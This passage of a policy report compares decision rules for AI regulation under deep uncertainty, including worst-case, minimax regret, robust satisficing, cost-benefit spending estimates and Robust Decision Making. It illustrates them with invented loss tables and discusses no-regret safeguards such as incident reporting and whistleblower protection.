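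The objection to the worst-case rule is that it ignores most of the table. Suppose License cost nothing in the first two futures and 36 in the third. The rule would still require Halt, which costs 35 in every future, even if the chance of the irreversible future were one in a trillion. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, calls the rule's decisions "often too conservative".

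Farber's reply is to soften the rule. Under what economists call α-maxmin, the official gives each strategy a score that combines its worst and best outcomes:

score = α × worst loss + (1 − α) × smallest loss

The number α runs from 0 for a complete optimist to 1 for a complete pessimist, and the rule chooses the policy with the lowest score. In the invented table, that is Wait if α is below about 0.06, Prepare from there to about 0.24, License from there to about 0.71, and Halt above that. Farber likes the method because a politician can understand the questions involved, which are how good and how bad things could plausibly get, and how pessimistic the government should be. But the score still leaves out everything between the extremes, so Prepare's loss in the correctable future could rise from 15 to 69 without changing its score.

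### Minimax regret

Regret is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best strategy for that future. The official works out the largest regret for each strategy and picks the strategy for which it is smallest:

R(a,i) = L(a,i) − the smallest loss that any strategy has in future i

choose a to minimise max R(a,i) over all futures i

License has a regret of 12 in the mild future, where it loses 12 and Wait loses nothing. Its regret is 0 in the correctable future, where it is the best strategy, and 10 in the irreversible future, where it loses 10 more than Halt. Its largest regret is therefore 12, compared with 35 for both Prepare and Halt and 65 for Wait, so the rule selects License.

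*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* explains that minimax regret and the worst-case rule, which people sometimes confuse, agree only in special cases. The worst-case rule compares policies by how bad their outcomes could get, while minimax regret compares them by how much better the government could have done, which includes any benefits it gave up for nothing. Minimax regret therefore rules out Halt, which would leave society 35 points worse off if AI turned out to be harmless.

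*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied the rule to climate policy. It took 100 model structures from the published literature, derived candidate policies from them and ranked the policies by their largest regret. It averaged over uncertain quantities within each model and used regret only to compare results across models. An AI ministry could do the same with the dispute between those who see AI as a normal technology and those who see it as a potential rival to humanity. Each camp would estimate each policy's expected losses under its own model, and nobody would have to say how likely each model is to be right.

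The main objection to this rule is that a strategy's regret depends on which other strategies are on the list. Suppose someone adds a worldwide ban enforced by inspectors, with losses of 60, 60 and 5. The ban has the lowest loss in the irreversible future, so License's regret there rises from 10 to 40. Halt's largest regret is still 35, so the rule now picks Halt instead of License. The ban's largest regret is 60, far higher than either. An advocate of a halt could therefore get the rule to pick it by adding a more drastic option to the list.

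Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want strategies that won't look foolish in retrospect compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think a rule's resistance to spoilers like the worldwide ban should count for much more. They also doubt that regret is the right measure of a catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the planet uninhabitable and nobody could prevent it, no policy would involve any regret, but people would still call the outcome a catastrophe. A ministry that uses regret should at least settle its list of strategies before calculating any scores, then check whether adding or removing an option would change the winner.

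### Robust satisficing

Robust satisficing means choosing the strategy that does acceptably well across the widest range of futures. The official sets a limit T on the loss that society can accept, and counts:

choose a to maximise the number of futures i in which L(a,i) ≤ T

RAND's Robust Decision Making applies the idea to hundreds or thousands of computed futures, but three are enough to show how it works. With a limit of 50, License and Halt are acceptable in all three futures, while Wait and Prepare fail in the irreversible one. With a limit of 40, only Halt is acceptable in all three. With a limit of 20, Prepare and License do best, each acceptable in two futures, and Halt is acceptable in none. The choice of policy therefore depends heavily on the limit, and the official has to be able to defend that number.

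Mogensen and Thorstad object that counting futures implicitly brings in probabilities. Under a strict limit of 10, Wait and Prepare pass only in the mild future and License passes only in the correctable one, so the three tie. If an analyst divides the correctable future into "cyberattack" and "financial crash", each with the same losses as before, License passes in two futures and wins. If the analyst divides the mild future instead, Wait and Prepare win. The winner depends on how the analyst divides the futures, even though nothing in the world has changed, because the count gives every future equal weight, much as if each were equally likely.

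A possible reply from Mogensen and Thorstad is that analysts can count probability estimates instead of futures. For each estimate that the evidence allows, such as the four in the expected-loss table, the analyst would check whether a strategy's expected loss is acceptable. A probability measures how likely one of several possibilities is to be the true one, so if the evidence is too thin for any one estimate to be correct, the share of estimates under which a strategy is acceptable isn't a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade, and they concede that a count of futures is harder to defend this way, since exactly one future will happen. It is safer to treat the count of futures as a summary and look at which futures a strategy fails in.

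### Does satisficing have a justification of its own?

A government can look for a strategy that holds up on many views without satisficing, or settling for one that is merely acceptable. In the 1960s Martin Starr, whose work RAND's researchers cite as an inspiration, proposed choosing the strategy that is *best* on the largest share of probability estimates. Mogensen and Thorstad ask what satisficing offers that Starr's rule lacks.

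A ministry that has already scored four strategies side by side saves no effort by settling for a good-enough one instead of the best. Settling does save effort for the people Herbert Simon described, who look at options one at a time and stop at the first that is good enough. The methods for choosing this way also have no record of success to support them, because they are recent and the long-run effects of decisions made with them have yet to appear.

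Mogensen and Thorstad's own defence of robust satisficing comes from voting theory. If each probability estimate is a voter, and 60 voters think licensing best while 40 prefer Prepare, licensing wins under Starr's rule. Then civil servants draft two licensing schemes, one for a new agency and one for an existing ministry, and the 60 voters split equally between them. Prepare now wins with 40 votes to 30 for each scheme, although most voters still want licensing. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Most voters who accept one licensing scheme would accept the other, so drafting two doesn't hurt licensing's chances.

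This works only if the standard for "acceptable" is fixed in advance. RAND's researchers usually define it by regret, which lets a new option change the winner again. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend an absolute limit. They also admit that approval voting may not be the best voting system. Other systems avoid some of the faults of Starr's rule without a limit, and one of them might be better than both Starr's rule and approval voting.

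The voting argument therefore favors satisficing over one rival but does not fully justify it. The case for satisficing is stronger when a government has a reason for the particular limit it sets, because it then has a reason to care whether a strategy stays within that limit. Helgeson describes an example based on Boston's reservoirs, in which planners want at least a 95% chance of fully meeting the city's demand for water in any year. An AI regulator could set a similar standard, for instance that hospitals must be able to keep operating through a major cyberattack.

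Satisficing can also permit a choice that is plainly worse than another acceptable one. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating it as a necessary condition and using other grounds to choose among the strategies that meet it. In the invented table, a limit of 50 in every future leaves License and Halt. License then has the lower expected loss unless the official puts the chance of irreversible harm at about 70% or more. Applying the two rules in this order protects against an intolerable outcome without requiring a precise forecast.

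### Precaution in law

Lawyers discuss much of this as the precautionary principle. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on unreliable estimates. Tokson (2024), a law professor at the University of Utah, replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an essay for Lawfare, that their principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks. If a new technology creates a real risk of catastrophe that nobody can measure precisely, he argues, policymakers may follow the worst-case rule.

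Tokson's conclusion is milder than the worst-case rule. A minister following that rule would have to choose a halt if it were an option and had the least bad worst case. Tokson instead calls for meaningful regulation and describes SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of advanced models, as a small step in the right direction. He also accepts that regulation could be wrong if the innovation probably lost outweighed the harm prevented, which amounts to comparing expected losses. His essay is a good answer to anyone who thinks uncertainty excuses inaction, but it gives a minister little help in choosing between Prepare, License and Halt.

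Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the worst-case rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. His exceptions include worst cases that are very bad and not improbable, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis might recommend eliminating anyway, and situations in which officials cannot assign probabilities at all. In a 2024 article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, he argues that such situations do occur, contrary to a standard view in economics, and names AI as a possible case.

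Farber lists several precautionary principles that Sunstein has proposed. The weakest requires regulators only to take account of catastrophes, even highly unlikely ones. A stronger version adds a margin of safety, like an insurance premium, that depends on what the margin costs. The strictest requires regulators to identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. An official using the invented table could satisfy the weakest version by keeping the irreversible column, and the middle one by choosing Prepare and accepting a two-point loss if the world turns out to be mild. The strictest version favors Halt. A law that only tells a regulator to be "precautionary" could therefore mean any of these.

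American agencies have had more specific instructions, though not much more useful ones. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations, briefly covered cases where an agency could not estimate probabilities. The agency could present a range of plausible scenarios, along with any information about which was most likely, and was supposed to consider further research before making a rule. Farber objects that the guidance did not explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with them. An agency that followed it could publish the table of losses and stop there. He wants agencies to know about tools such as α-maxmin and Robust Decision Making, and to explain which they used and why, though he concedes that decision scientists have not agreed on the best one.

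A more technical argument for precaution concerns futures that are missing from the table. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) builds on the economists Grant and Quiggin's argument that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis based only on known risks will overrate options that depend on the unknown. The paper adds a leftover future for everything nobody has listed. A cautious option is then better if its smallest possible advantage in the leftover future, multiplied by that future's weight, is greater than its disadvantage in the listed futures.

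For the least worried official above, Wait beats Prepare by 1.73 points. Suppose she gives a 3% weight to futures nobody has thought of, and believes that waiting would score at least 60 points lower than preparing in such a future. Those futures then add at least 0.03 × 60 = 1.8 points in favour of Prepare, against 0.97 × 1.73 = 1.68 for Wait, so she should prefer Prepare. The argument works only if she has some reason to expect worse surprises from waiting. A long halt could bring surprises too, such as a natural pandemic that AI would have helped to stop.

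### The cost-benefit case for spending more

Regulators already put a price on small risks of death. They estimate the value of a statistical life from what people say they would pay, or actually pay, for a slightly lower risk. In the United States, that value is around $10 million. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this figure to AI. To avoid a 1% risk of death, a person should be willing to pay 1% × $10 million = $100,000, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States (about $85,000).

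That is a single sum for protecting the rest of a person's life. If the danger comes once, within the next 10 to 20 years, it works out at perhaps 5–10% of income a year. It is also the price of removing the whole risk, so Jones has to allow for how much of the risk money can remove. His rough version multiplies three numbers:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%

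Here s is the share of national income to spend. The effectiveness of 0.01 means spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The 180 is $10 million divided by American consumption per person, about $56,000 a year. The result is about 1.8% of national income, counting only people alive today.

Jones's full model gives higher figures. He assumes a 1% risk, half of which money could remove, and that spending a whole year's national income would eliminate half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of income every year for ten years. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% but was zero in about a third of them, because the risk was very small or the spending didn't work. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of national income in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate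 of about 0.3%, though he admits that few people think 4% was the ideal amount. He told Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's business school, that the right number for AI "is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion. The benefit comes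 later than the cost, so they discount it by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

They chose cautious values for this calculation, including 0.1 points where they think 0.5 is a better estimate. But both figures are their own judgement. They support the 0.1 by asking the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The package would still pay for itself at about 0.06 points, but a sceptic who put the effect at 0.01 points would reject it. The package also consists mostly of defences against pandemics, with at most $10 billion for research on AI safety and governance. A minister can therefore learn little from the total about AI rules, and it leaves out the benefits that a licence or a halt would delay.

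Both papers favour spending far more, but they differ greatly on how much that spending would reduce the risk. On Jones's baseline assumptions, the first 0.1 percentage points of reduction would cost about a third of a year's national income, or roughly $10 trillion. Shulman and Thornley expect at least the same reduction for less than $400 billion, although theirs also covers nuclear war and pandemics. Both papers use ordinary values for a human life, so a minister would learn more from asking what particular safeguards achieve than from refining that value.

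Cost-benefit analysis also has to count AI's potential benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, assumes that transformative AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year. Even so, in their model, developing it is worthwhile only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. If nobody can stop its development and the risk is 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid that risk.

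An earlier model by Jones allows for much larger risks under some conditions. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), one is that people expect AI to lengthen their lives a great deal. Another is that each doubling of income adds about as much to people's well-being as the last, even when they are rich. If extra income matters much less once people are rich, extremely fast growth cannot compensate for a risk of losing everything. The 0.28% figure therefore depends on an assumption about what people want as well as on economics.

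### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Critics of expected-loss reasoning worry that it can justify anything, because someone can imagine a harm large enough to make the expected loss enormous, however small the probability.

This problem came up in court before it came up in AI policy. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop a particle accelerator that plaintiffs feared would destroy the Earth, discusses a calculation in which the judge Richard Posner valued a human life at only $50,000 because the probability of disaster was so small. The article objects that a life does not become less valuable when the danger to it becomes less likely. At the more usual $5 million per life, six billion lives are worth $30 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing them is an expected loss of $30,000, for which no court would close a major laboratory.

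The sum is much larger if it includes people not yet born. The article values a year of life at $129,000. If six billion people lived on Earth for another billion years (an assumption made here for illustration), the same one-in-a-trillion chance of losing those years would amount to an expected loss of about $774 billion.

Shulman and Thornley say that this argument "overshoots". A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have reason to pay researchers to stay away from even slightly risky technologies, build sealed refuges for people trained to restart civilisation, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. They think voters would remove such a government, and they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it reflects what living people are willing to pay. This practical answer won't satisfy someone who believes that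 future people matter as much as living people, but it gives a democratic government a limit it can explain.

With that limit, expected loss does not justify every precaution. If Jones's baseline risk falls from 1% to 0.1% and nothing else changes, the best amount to spend is zero, because any spending would cost more than the expected value of the lives it saved. The worst-case rule has no such cutoff, because it gives a one-in-a-trillion catastrophe the same weight as a likely one. The objection about tiny probabilities therefore applies more strongly to strict precaution than to cost-benefit analysis.

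Many of the disputed probabilities are not tiny. An American's chance of dying in a road accident over ten years is about 0.1%, and few people think it fanatical to require seat belts against a risk of that size. An official who doubts the higher estimates of AI risk can test whether a measure would still be worthwhile if the risk were 0.1% over ten years. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, $10 billion of research on AI safety would be worth the cost if it removed about one sixty-fifth of that risk. A measure that cost $3 trillion, about a tenth of a year's national income, would fail the test even if it removed the risk entirely.

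## Testing strategies against many futures

The invented loss table in the last section gave each strategy one exact loss in each future. Real officials don't know whether the loss from licensing would be 12 points or 24, or how likely an irreversible disaster is. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that when uncertainty is this deep, analysis built on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which he and others at RAND developed, starts with a proposed strategy instead of a prediction. Analysts vary everything they are unsure of, run the strategy through the combinations on a computer, and look for the ones in which it fails.

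### The steps in a small example

The analysts first sit down with the people who have a stake in the decision and list four things: the goals, the strategies, the uncertainties, and the model that connects them. Take the $10 billion testing rule from the start of this report. The goal is for the rule to avert more expected loss than it costs, and the strategies are to adopt it or not. Officials are unsure of the chance of disaster, the damage it would do, and how much of the risk the rule would remove. The model is a single multiplication:

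expected loss averted = chance of disaster × damage × share of the risk removed

The next step is to run all 12 combinations of the three values for the chance, two for the damage and two for the share removed.

| Chance of disaster | Damage | Loss averted if the rule removes 10% of the risk | Loss averted if it removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $2 trillion | $0.4 billion | $2 billion |
| 0.2% | $20 trillion | $4 billion | $20 billion |
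| 2% | $2 trillion | $4 billion | $20 billion |
| 2% | $20 trillion | $40 billion | $200 billion |
| 10% | $2 trillion | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| 10% | $20 trillion | $200 billion | $1,000 billion |

The analysts then compute regret in every run. In runs where the rule averts only $0.4 billion, adopting it has a regret of $9.6 billion, because doing nothing would have been better by that amount. In runs where it averts $1,000 billion, doing nothing has a regret of $990 billion.

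The rule fails in four runs, each of which combines at least two of three unfavourable assumptions: a 0.2% chance of disaster, the smaller damage, and a risk reduction of only 10%. It never fails when the chance of disaster is 10%. In a real study with thousands of runs, nobody could see such a pattern by eye, so analysts use statistical programs that search for a short description of the failures.

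Once officials know where the rule fails, they can try to fix it. Suppose they limit it to the few most powerful models, which cuts the cost to $3 billion and keeps four-fifths of the benefit. The narrow rule fails in only two runs, but in the most dangerous run it leaves society $193 billion worse off than the full rule would. An official who mainly wants to avoid wasting money will prefer the narrow rule, while one who applies minimax regret will choose the full rule, whose largest regret is still $9.6 billion. RDM identifies this trade-off and leaves the choice to the officials.

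### A water plan and an insurance law

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California, planned to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water to serve a fast-growing region. The plan ignored climate change. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND began helping the agency test the plan in 2007.

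The agency judged the plan by a fixed limit instead of by regret. A run counted as a failure if the combined cost of supplying water and of any shortages was at least 20% above the plan's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of 200 runs. This does not mean it had a 60% chance of failure, because the runs cover a range of assumptions with no likelihood assigned to each. Three of the six uncertain factors accounted for the failures: rainfall at least 10% lower, at least 3% less rain seeping into the aquifers, and worse climate effects on imported water than the agency expected. The plan ran into serious trouble only if all three happened together.

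RAND then tried a version with the same first steps, in which the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap passed a set size. Failures fell to about 30. More recycling and more storage of surplus water in the near term cut them to 25, and the agency chose that version. Adopting every improvement at once would have removed nearly all the failures, but it was the hardest option to carry out. Regular checking and correcting accounted for about 90 of the 95 failures the chosen plan avoided, which is encouraging for anyone who has to write AI rules before the facts are known.

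These figures come from RAND's own account and describe how the plan did in a model, not what the region has since paid for water. The political result is more persuasive. According to Lempert and colleagues, the exercise helped the agency win support for the plan even from customers who doubted climate change. Those customers could back the plan without first agreeing on a forecast.

RDM can also reveal an unnoticed assumption that determines a policy analysis's conclusion. During the 2007 debate that led the US Congress to renew the federal terrorism insurance programme, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the programme would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without it, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a big attack. RAND varied that payment from 0 to 100% of uninsured losses, along with 16 other factors, over thousands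 of model runs. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any assumption other than zero would have reversed the agencies' conclusion.

### Where the best choice switches

The same kind of test works on the loss table, and with only the mild and irreversible futures it needs no computer. Let q be the chance of the irreversible future. The expected losses are then:

Wait: 100q

Prepare: 2 + 68q

License: 12 + 33q

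Halt: 35

Setting two of these equal gives a switching point, the probability at which the best strategy changes. Wait and Prepare are equal when 32q = 2, so q is 6.25%. The best strategy changes from Prepare to License at 10/35, or about 28.6%, and from License to Halt at 23/33, or about 69.7%.

Someone who puts the chance at 8% and someone who puts it at 25% should both choose Prepare, so they don't need to agree on the number to make this decision. People whose estimates fall just either side of a switching point will choose differently, but their options have similar expected losses. At 5%, for instance, Wait has an expected loss of 5 and Prepare 5.4. Some disagreements still matter, as in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, where the sceptics' 0.12% would lead to Wait and the concerned group's 20% to Prepare, if those figures are taken as estimates of q.

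These results all depend on the losses in the table, which are guesses. If License's loss in the mild future were 24 instead of 12, because permits delayed more useful products than officials expected, its expected loss would become 24 + 21q.

| Best strategy | If License costs 12 in the mild future | If License costs 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | below 6.25% | below 6.25% |
| Prepare | 6.25% to 28.6% | 6.25% to 46.8% |
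| License | 28.6% to 69.7% | 46.8% to 52.4% |
| Halt | above 69.7% | above 52.4% |

If two officials agree that the chance is 40%, but one assumes a loss of 12 and the other a loss of 24, the first should choose License and the second Prepare. The assumed losses can therefore matter as much as the odds, though public argument about AI focuses mostly on the odds. The cost of a permit system is also much easier to study than the chance of an irreversible disaster.

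Doubling the cost of License also lowers the probability at which Halt becomes the best choice, from 69.7% to 52.4%. A company that persuades an already worried government that licensing is ruinously expensive may therefore be making the case for a ban. If License cost more than about 25.6 in the mild future, it would not be the best choice at any probability.

### How far anyone has done this for AI

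As of October 2026, no published study appears to have applied the full robust decision making (RDM) procedure to strategies against catastrophic AI risk. People have explained the method, recommended it and sketched models for it.

A two-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, introduces the tools to AI governance researchers. The first part, *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, grew out of a 2022 talk. In the second, the author proposes an agent-based model, a simulation in which actors such as developers, regulators and users each follow their own rules and react to one another. The author gives what he or she calls a rough and preliminary outline of how such a model might treat existential risk, but does not run one.

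A more practical project proposal from 2026 calls for an open-source model that can generate tens of thousands of futures, perhaps with a consultancy to adapt it for individual think tanks. In its examples, China might blockade or invade Taiwan, the chip factories there might or might not survive, and the United States might or might not have stockpiled chips beforehand. Even a few such uncertainties produce more combinations than a workshop can discuss. The author knew of nobody doing this work for AI governance.

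*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM to governments deciding which emergency capabilities to build. It favours capabilities useful in many futures, along with cheap protection against the most severe ones. It also claims that extending existing national planning to AI "demands little new" beyond a broad enough set of scenarios. That seems optimistic for RDM, because analysts also need some model of how much each capability would help in each scenario, and this is where AI policy has the least evidence.

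Other publications call for more simulation without naming RDM. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls simulation and modelling essential, and *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) counts simulation among the most underused tools in AI governance. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) describes a laboratory in which simulated firms would respond to proposed rules, so that regulators could spot rules that undermine each other or increase the harm they are meant to reduce. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) ran simulations, but only to study how much authority an organisation should give an AI system whose reliability changes. Its policy gave the AI less authority when the evidence got worse and more when it improved.

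For now, governments mostly have written scenarios and exercises. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), builds five scenarios from six critical uncertainties. It leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can test policies against the scenarios. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, offers five more for the same purpose. Girven reports that policymakers, researchers and business people have played through AGI crises in 52 two-hour exercises at RAND. These methods make people think about futures they would rather ignore, but they cover few possibilities. Six uncertainties with just two settings each give 64 combinations, so five scenarios leave out most of the ways a policy could fail.

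### Testing a proposal by writing it out

The AI Futures Project, a research group that Daniel Kokotajlo heads, asks anyone with a policy proposal to test it by writing a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. Under this method, described in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the writer asks at each step what happens next and whether every actor is following its own incentives. The group believes that many proposals would fail this test.

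Liability is one of its examples. Suppose that in 2027 an American company is using an AI system to speed up its research fiftyfold and isn't sure that the system is aligned. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of the system if it continues, but it loses the race if it stops. The threat of a lawsuit changes little at that point. The group accepts that liability may be meant for a different danger, such as misuse, or as one part of a larger package. In that case, it advises writing the story in which liability does make the difference and then asking how likely that story is.

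The method also helped the group find one of its own mistakes. Its members wanted a story in which the United States and China agreed to pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers, but then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, and moved that work up their list of real priorities.

That story became *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Under its central proposal, Plan A, the two countries make a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends adopting the plan and predicts only what would happen afterward. The story therefore can't test whether governments would ever sign the deal, a prospect that Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares to "a fairy tale".

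The plan might fail even if they did sign. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, relays an objection that Tom Davidson calls the problem of "dry tinder". Under the plan, countries keep building computing power but agree not to use it for the most dangerous research. If the deal collapsed, they could turn all that power to the research at once. Limiting the computing power itself would be safer in that future. An RDM study would look for this kind of weakness systematically, by varying the year the deal breaks down and the number of chips that exist by then. Larsen wants more written scenarios that change the plan's assumptions, and notes that nobody has publicly worked through any rival plan in nearly as much depth.

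Writers can come to believe a vivid, detailed scenario, and the AI Futures Project names over-attachment to a single scenario as perhaps the biggest risk of its method. Writing a scenario can reveal that a plan needs a technology nobody has built, which would not show up in a simulation unless the programmer had already thought of it. Simulations are useful for finding plans that work only if three lucky things happen together, a weakness that a single story in which all three happen cannot reveal.

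### What goes wrong

A computer can only vary the factors someone has put into the model, so ten thousand runs that vary six factors don't test a seventh. The large number of runs makes the test look more thorough than it is. Every run omits the unimagined disasters that worry Carpenter and colleagues, and a model built in early 2026 could easily have left out anything like the break-in at Hugging Face. Analysts can reduce the problem by asking a strategy's opponents to describe futures in which they think it would fail, and by having the computer search for counterexamples to its own results, but neither step helps with a danger that no one involved can imagine.

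The lack of past cases weakens forecasts of AI catastrophe and also makes models of AI policy hard to check. A water agency has years of records on rainfall and demand, but nobody has observed developers working under a licensing system for superintelligence. Two models can fit everything known today, yet one can predict that licensing makes disaster less likely and the other that it drives the work abroad. The sensible course is to run both and see whether the same strategy performs well in each. The 2026 project proposal acknowledges that sharing a single model would make matters worse, because think tanks that now make different mistakes would start making the same ones.

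Counting futures can bring in hidden probabilities, as Mogensen and Thorstad objected, and so can the ranges that an analyst picks. Suppose an analyst who avoids forecasts tests the four strategies of the original two-future table at chances of irreversible disaster from 0.1% to 100%, and counts how often each one is best. If the chances rise in equal steps, License is best in about 41% of the runs and Wait in about 6%. If they rise in equal multiples, with as many runs between 0.1% and 1% as between 10% and 100%, Wait is best in about 60% and License in about 13%. The range and the losses are the same in both tests, so the analyst has determined the result by choosing the spacing, probably without meaning to.

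The extremes of a range also matter. Larsen reports his group's best guess that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a factor of six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. An analyst who tests only values from 3.5 to 8 leaves out the remaining 20% of the probability, including the cases where cutting computing power hardly helps.

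An analyst should therefore publish the ranges and the spacing, and show whether different choices would change the result. Reporting the switching points is often better than reporting the count of wins. The switch from Prepare to License happens at 28.6% however the analyst samples the runs, so officials can argue openly about whether they are above or below that figure.

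## Picking measures that most views support

Some safeguards have benefits that exceed their costs on every view in the dispute, from the sceptics' to the worried camp's. A government can adopt these no-regret measures while experts still disagree about the probabilities. A low-regret measure has benefits that fall only slightly short of its costs on some view.

In the invented loss table, Prepare is low-regret because it does only 2 points worse than waiting if the future is mild. To be no-regret, it would have to make up those 2 points by preventing ordinary trouble, such as fraud or faulty hospital software. Both terms are relative to doing nothing, whereas minimax regret compares each strategy with the best one available. A no-regret measure can therefore still leave society far worse off than a stronger measure would.

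### A four-part test

The term is common in planning for climate change. *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008) applies it to steps that bring benefits even if the climate stays the same. Ranger, Millner and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptation in the UK*, add that such steps must not limit a country's flexibility to cope with later changes. A water company that repairs leaking pipes saves water in any climate and can still build a reservoir later.

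A similar test for an AI safeguard has four parts:

1. It pays on the sceptic's view, even if the risk of catastrophe is negligible.
2. It pays on the worried view, where the risk is high.
3. A government can reverse it at a modest cost.
4. It closes off no stronger measure.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask governments for policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented below the essay that such policies should surely also help if the risk is high. A policy can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, a subsidy for publishing model weights might be helpful on balance if AI is a normal technology but do great harm if it isn't.

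The first two parts come down to one sum:

net benefit = B + q × r × D − C

B is the ordinary harm that the measure prevents, q is the chance of disaster, r is the share of that risk the measure removes, D is the damage a disaster would do, and C is the cost. Suppose a testing programme costs $1 billion, prevents $900 million of ordinary harm and removes 1% of the risk of a $2 trillion disaster. An official who puts the chance of disaster at 10% expects a net gain of $1.9 billion. One who puts it at 0.1% expects a net loss of $80 million, so the programme is only low-regret. If its designers can cut the cost to $850 million, it yields a net gain even when q is zero. That 15% cut is likely to be easier than getting the two officials to agree on q.

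### Five candidates

| Measure | Gain on the sceptic's view | Gain on the worried view | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Better records of fraud, errors and outages | Early signs of agents escaping control | Staff time, a public office to investigate, legal exposure for firms |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposure of ordinary negligence and deceit | News of dangerous work that a firm keeps secret | Legal fees, some false complaints, some leaked trade secrets |
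| Security of model weights | Protection of a valuable asset from thieves | Dangerous models stay out of hostile hands | Equipment, staff and slower research |
| Third-party evaluation | Independent evidence that products work | Discovery of some dangerous abilities in time | Auditors' fees, access to company secrets, possible delay |
| Cyber and biological defences | Protection from attackers who use no AI | Less damage from attackers who do | A large bill for taxpayers, hospitals and utilities |

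Incident reporting qualifies if the rules are simple. Volunteers already collect public reports of AI failures, but they depend largely on what journalists choose to cover. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, want a public system with government funding and investigative powers, like those in aviation. They expect serious opposition, because companies fought similar duties to disclose cyberattacks. A government might try to win the companies' cooperation by promising that nobody could sue them over a reported incident. That would weaken liability, so incident reporting would no longer keep stronger measures available.

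Whistleblower protection is probably the least burdensome of the five measures, and the burden tends to be lightest where the sceptics are right, because employees of a careful company have little to report. A legislature can repeal the law, but nobody can take back a secret that an employee has already revealed.

Protecting model weights is harder to classify. A developer has commercial reasons to keep ordinary thieves out, so basic security easily qualifies as a measure most views support. Stopping a determined foreign intelligence service would cost far more, and a sceptic may see little public benefit in it. Narayanan and Kapoor count stolen weights among the shocks that society should be able to absorb, and a security rule that grew into a ban on publishing weights would clearly conflict with their view. Ordinary security still helps keep stronger measures available, because a government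 can't control a model after thieves have copied it.

Arnold and Toner suggest that American agencies buy certain AI systems only if an outside auditor has certified them. They also propose a public body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of company accounts. Most views can support third-party evaluation as long as it only supplies information. If a developer needs a good result before it may release a model, the evaluation becomes a licence, and many sceptics will withdraw their support. The agreement therefore has to specify what happens after a bad result.

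### Resilience

Defences against cyber and biological attack are part of a broader approach that Narayanan and Kapoor set out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The approach is to build resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They distinguish harm from a shock, such as the theft of a model or a sudden improvement in what attackers can do. Under this approach, governments should make shocks less likely to lead to harm, and limit the damage when they do.

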